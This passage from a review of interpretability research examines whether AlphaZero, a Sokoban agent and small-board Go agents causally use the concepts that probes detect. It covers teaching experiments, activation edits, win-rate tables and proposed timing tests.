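
v·z (preferred line) ≥ v·z (worse line)

at every step they compared. The result, a concept vector, represents something that is stronger in the lines AlphaZero prefers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

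The search for advanced concepts in AlphaZero used positions in which the final network and a version from 512,000 training steps, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. A set of 1,308 AlphaZero games yielded 3,974 such positions. This method shows that the preferred move changed late in training, but it doesn't show when the concept behind the move emerged.

For the teaching test, the teacher was the final AlphaZero and the student was an earlier checkpoint of the same program. Schut and colleagues chose the latest checkpoint whose favourite move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the positions for a concept. They then trained it on example positions to minimise

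KL = t₁ log(t₁/s₁) + t₂ log(t₂/s₂) + …

where each t is the teacher's probability for a move and each s is the student's. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree completely. Schut and colleagues kept some positions out of the training set and counted how often the student and teacher had the same favourite move in them.

Students trained on examples of a concept improved on new positions for that concept and, to a lesser extent, on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on random positions improved much less on both.

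Schut and colleagues plot the gains for individual concepts but give no overall figure for the rise in agreement. They estimate that 50 epochs (passes through the examples) achieved what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 "epochs" of ordinary self-play training, where "epochs" presumably means training steps. Their appendix gives 5 epochs instead of 50. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, states that examples chosen with a random vector would bring no improvement, but the preprint reports a smaller improvement in its control.

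Another test suggests that the students learned something specific. Schut and colleagues used a statistical model to link concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. Students taught one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after allowing for how easy each concept was to learn.

This experiment comes closer to a causal test than the probing studies because it changed what the network learned and when. The student was a checkpoint from before AlphaZero had adopted most of these moves. After training on examples of the concept, it adopted them earlier than AlphaZero had. Students that started from the same checkpoint but trained on other positions changed less.

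However, the students learned from the teacher's moves, and the concept vector only selected the positions. The training therefore changed behaviour directly, and the test measured only behaviour. To show that the concept was responsible for the gain, the researchers would also need to find it in the students' activations after training and show that erasing it reversed the gain.

A student could instead have learned which moves suit a group of similar positions. This would be easier with examples of one concept, which probably resemble each other more than random positions do. The examples came from 30,000 positions in AlphaZero's games. If these were the same 1,308 games, each contributed about 23 positions on average, so near-identical positions from one game could have been in both the training and test sets. The control in the appendix reduces the problem of similarity within a concept,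 because it uses a random vector to select positions that also have something in common.

The results also come from an unusual set of concepts. The teaching filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, so most of AlphaZero's concept vectors may not be teachable in this way. The remaining concepts concern subtle plans from late in training, which may develop differently from basic concepts like material. The students also had a finished AlphaZero to imitate, whereas an agent in self-play must learn from its own search and game results.

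### Strengthening a concept in the finished network

Schut and colleagues also edited the final network's activations directly. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by theme, such as knight outposts and open files, with 100 puzzles per theme. For each theme they found a concept vector v and mixed it into the activations:

edited z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the size of the replacement. The researchers then checked whether the raw policy's highest-probability move solved the puzzle.

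Strengthening a concept could help the network solve puzzles on that theme. The improvement was larger for concept vectors that had done better on positions outside their training set. This is some evidence that the network uses the concepts to choose moves.

However, the edit also shrank the original activations. Schut and colleagues chose β = 0.01, which, with α at 0.5, halves the activations and adds a concept vector only 0.5% as long as they originally were. Shrinking the activations might change the favourite move by itself. The researchers could have measured this effect by adding a random vector of the same size, but they compared better and worse concept vectors instead.

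Strong edits can also lower the validation score. When they edited the policy head, the part of the network that produces the move probabilities, the score fell from 59.4 at β = 0.01 to 40.3 at β = 2.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence that an agent uses the concepts probes find comes from a Sokoban agent, though Sokoban is a single-player game and the agent was not trained by self-play. Bush and colleagues used probes to read from the agent's memory, square by square, where it planned to walk and push boxes.

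The memory holds 32 activations for each square in each of the network's three layers. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never). To change the agent's plan for a square, Bush and colleagues took the weights for the answer they wanted and added them to that square's activations.

The researchers built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution, and the agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction that pointed the agent towards the long one. In half of the puzzles the agent chose its own path, and in the other half it chose the path of a box. Each half had 200 puzzles, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

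An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random weights of similar size:

| Path edited | Layer | Success with probe weights | Success with random weights | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 60.9 |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 60.3 |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 71.0 |
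| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% | 24.7 |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% | 41.8 |
| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% | 76.5 |

Damage to the network probably doesn't explain these results, because a badly disrupted agent would be unlikely to complete the puzzle by the intended route. The random edits succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, though the rate varied greatly between random vectors. Evidently, disturbing the squares on the short route was sometimes enough to make the agent go the other way. Edits using the probe weights succeeded much more often, so the direction of the weights mattered as well as their size.

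In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edits also changed the plan that probes read from unedited squares. The agent seems to have worked out a new route based on the edited squares rather than just following one instruction at a time.

The timing evidence is weaker. At about the same point in training, the plans became readable, the agent began to benefit from extra time before acting, and it became able to use that time to improve its plan.

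Bush and colleagues take this as further evidence that the agent uses the plans. But they edited only the finished agent, so the link between the two developments during training is still a correlation. Some other change, such as better memory, could have made both the plans more readable and the extra time more useful.

A plan is also an unusually favourable concept for this kind of experiment. It describes what the agent is about to do, so changing it should change the next moves. Material advantage, by contrast, is a fact about the position, and the right response to it depends on the rest of the board. The success of the Sokoban edits therefore doesn't mean that editing a chess agent's representation of material would change its moves as predictably.

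### Overriding concepts in small-board Go

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, reports an even more direct link between concepts and moves, but this is largely because of how the agents work. Pravetz trained three agents for Go on a 7×7 board, none of them by self-play. Two learned by playing against GnuGo, a conventional Go program, and one learned by imitating it.

After this training, Pravetz froze the part of each network that processes the board and sorted its activations into 64 clusters. Each cluster counts as a concept, although nobody defined it in advance or gave it a human meaning. Pravetz then trained a new policy that received only the cluster's number as input.

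Pravetz tested whether the concepts affected the moves by replacing the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 trials. In the median position, four of the five replacements changed the move.

This test could hardly have failed, because the cluster number was the policy's only information about the position. Changing the number would change the move unless the policy treated both numbers alike or the position allowed few moves. The 69.4% mainly shows how often different clusters led to different moves. In AlphaZero, a concept is only one of many influences on a move, so an edit has to show whether the concept affects the move alongside the others.

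The design also ensured that the concepts came first, because the clusters existed before Pravetz trained the policy. The tests covered only finished policies, so they can't show which would come first in an agent that learns both together.

A second experiment is more informative. Pravetz let the agent play normally except when one chosen concept came up, and then replaced its move with a random legal one. Without this interference, the agent won all its games against GnuGo. With it, the results over 500 games per concept were:

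| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

C47 came up about twice as often as C16 but mattered far less. Such differences could mislead studies of when concepts emerge. A probe's score is an average over many positions, and it may rise mainly because of positions in which the concept hardly affects the result. The concept might become readable at a different checkpoint in the positions that decide games.

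The exact figures are less reliable. GnuGo was such a weak opponent on this board that a policy reduced to one fixed action won 97.2% of its games. Clusterings from different random starting points also agreed poorly, scoring only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Pravetz also reports that removing three of the concepts improved the win rate, which is impossible from a baseline of 100%.

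### How could researchers test the timing directly?

Bush and colleagues could repeat their edits at every checkpoint, fitting new probes each time. This would show both when probes could first detect the plans and when the plans began to influence the agent's moves. If play improved while the edits still had no effect, the agent probably learned to play better in some other way and came to rely on the plans later. The same method could work for self-play agents, including Leela, where Sandmann and colleagues' edits have so far shown only that a fully trained network can override its own look-ahead.

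A stronger test would give a concept to an agent early. Researchers could take a Hex checkpoint from before bridges become readable in the network's activations and train its middle layers to predict whether a board contains a bridge. The labels would come from the definition of a bridge and would not include recommended moves. A second copy would learn to predict scrambled labels, and both would then return to self-play. If the copy that learned about bridges passed the bridge tests sooner, the concept would have helped cause the improvement.

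Researchers could also try to delay the concept by penalising the network whenever a probe can read it. If the agent still learned to play bridges at the usual point in training, it wouldn't seem to need the concept in that form. But the network might learn to encode the concept in a way the probe can't read, and the penalty might also remove other useful information. A delay in play would therefore be harder to interpret than the result of the experiment that adds the concept.

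Both experiments should measure play with and without search, since a new concept could change the moves that search chooses before it changes the raw policy. They would also need several training runs for each condition.
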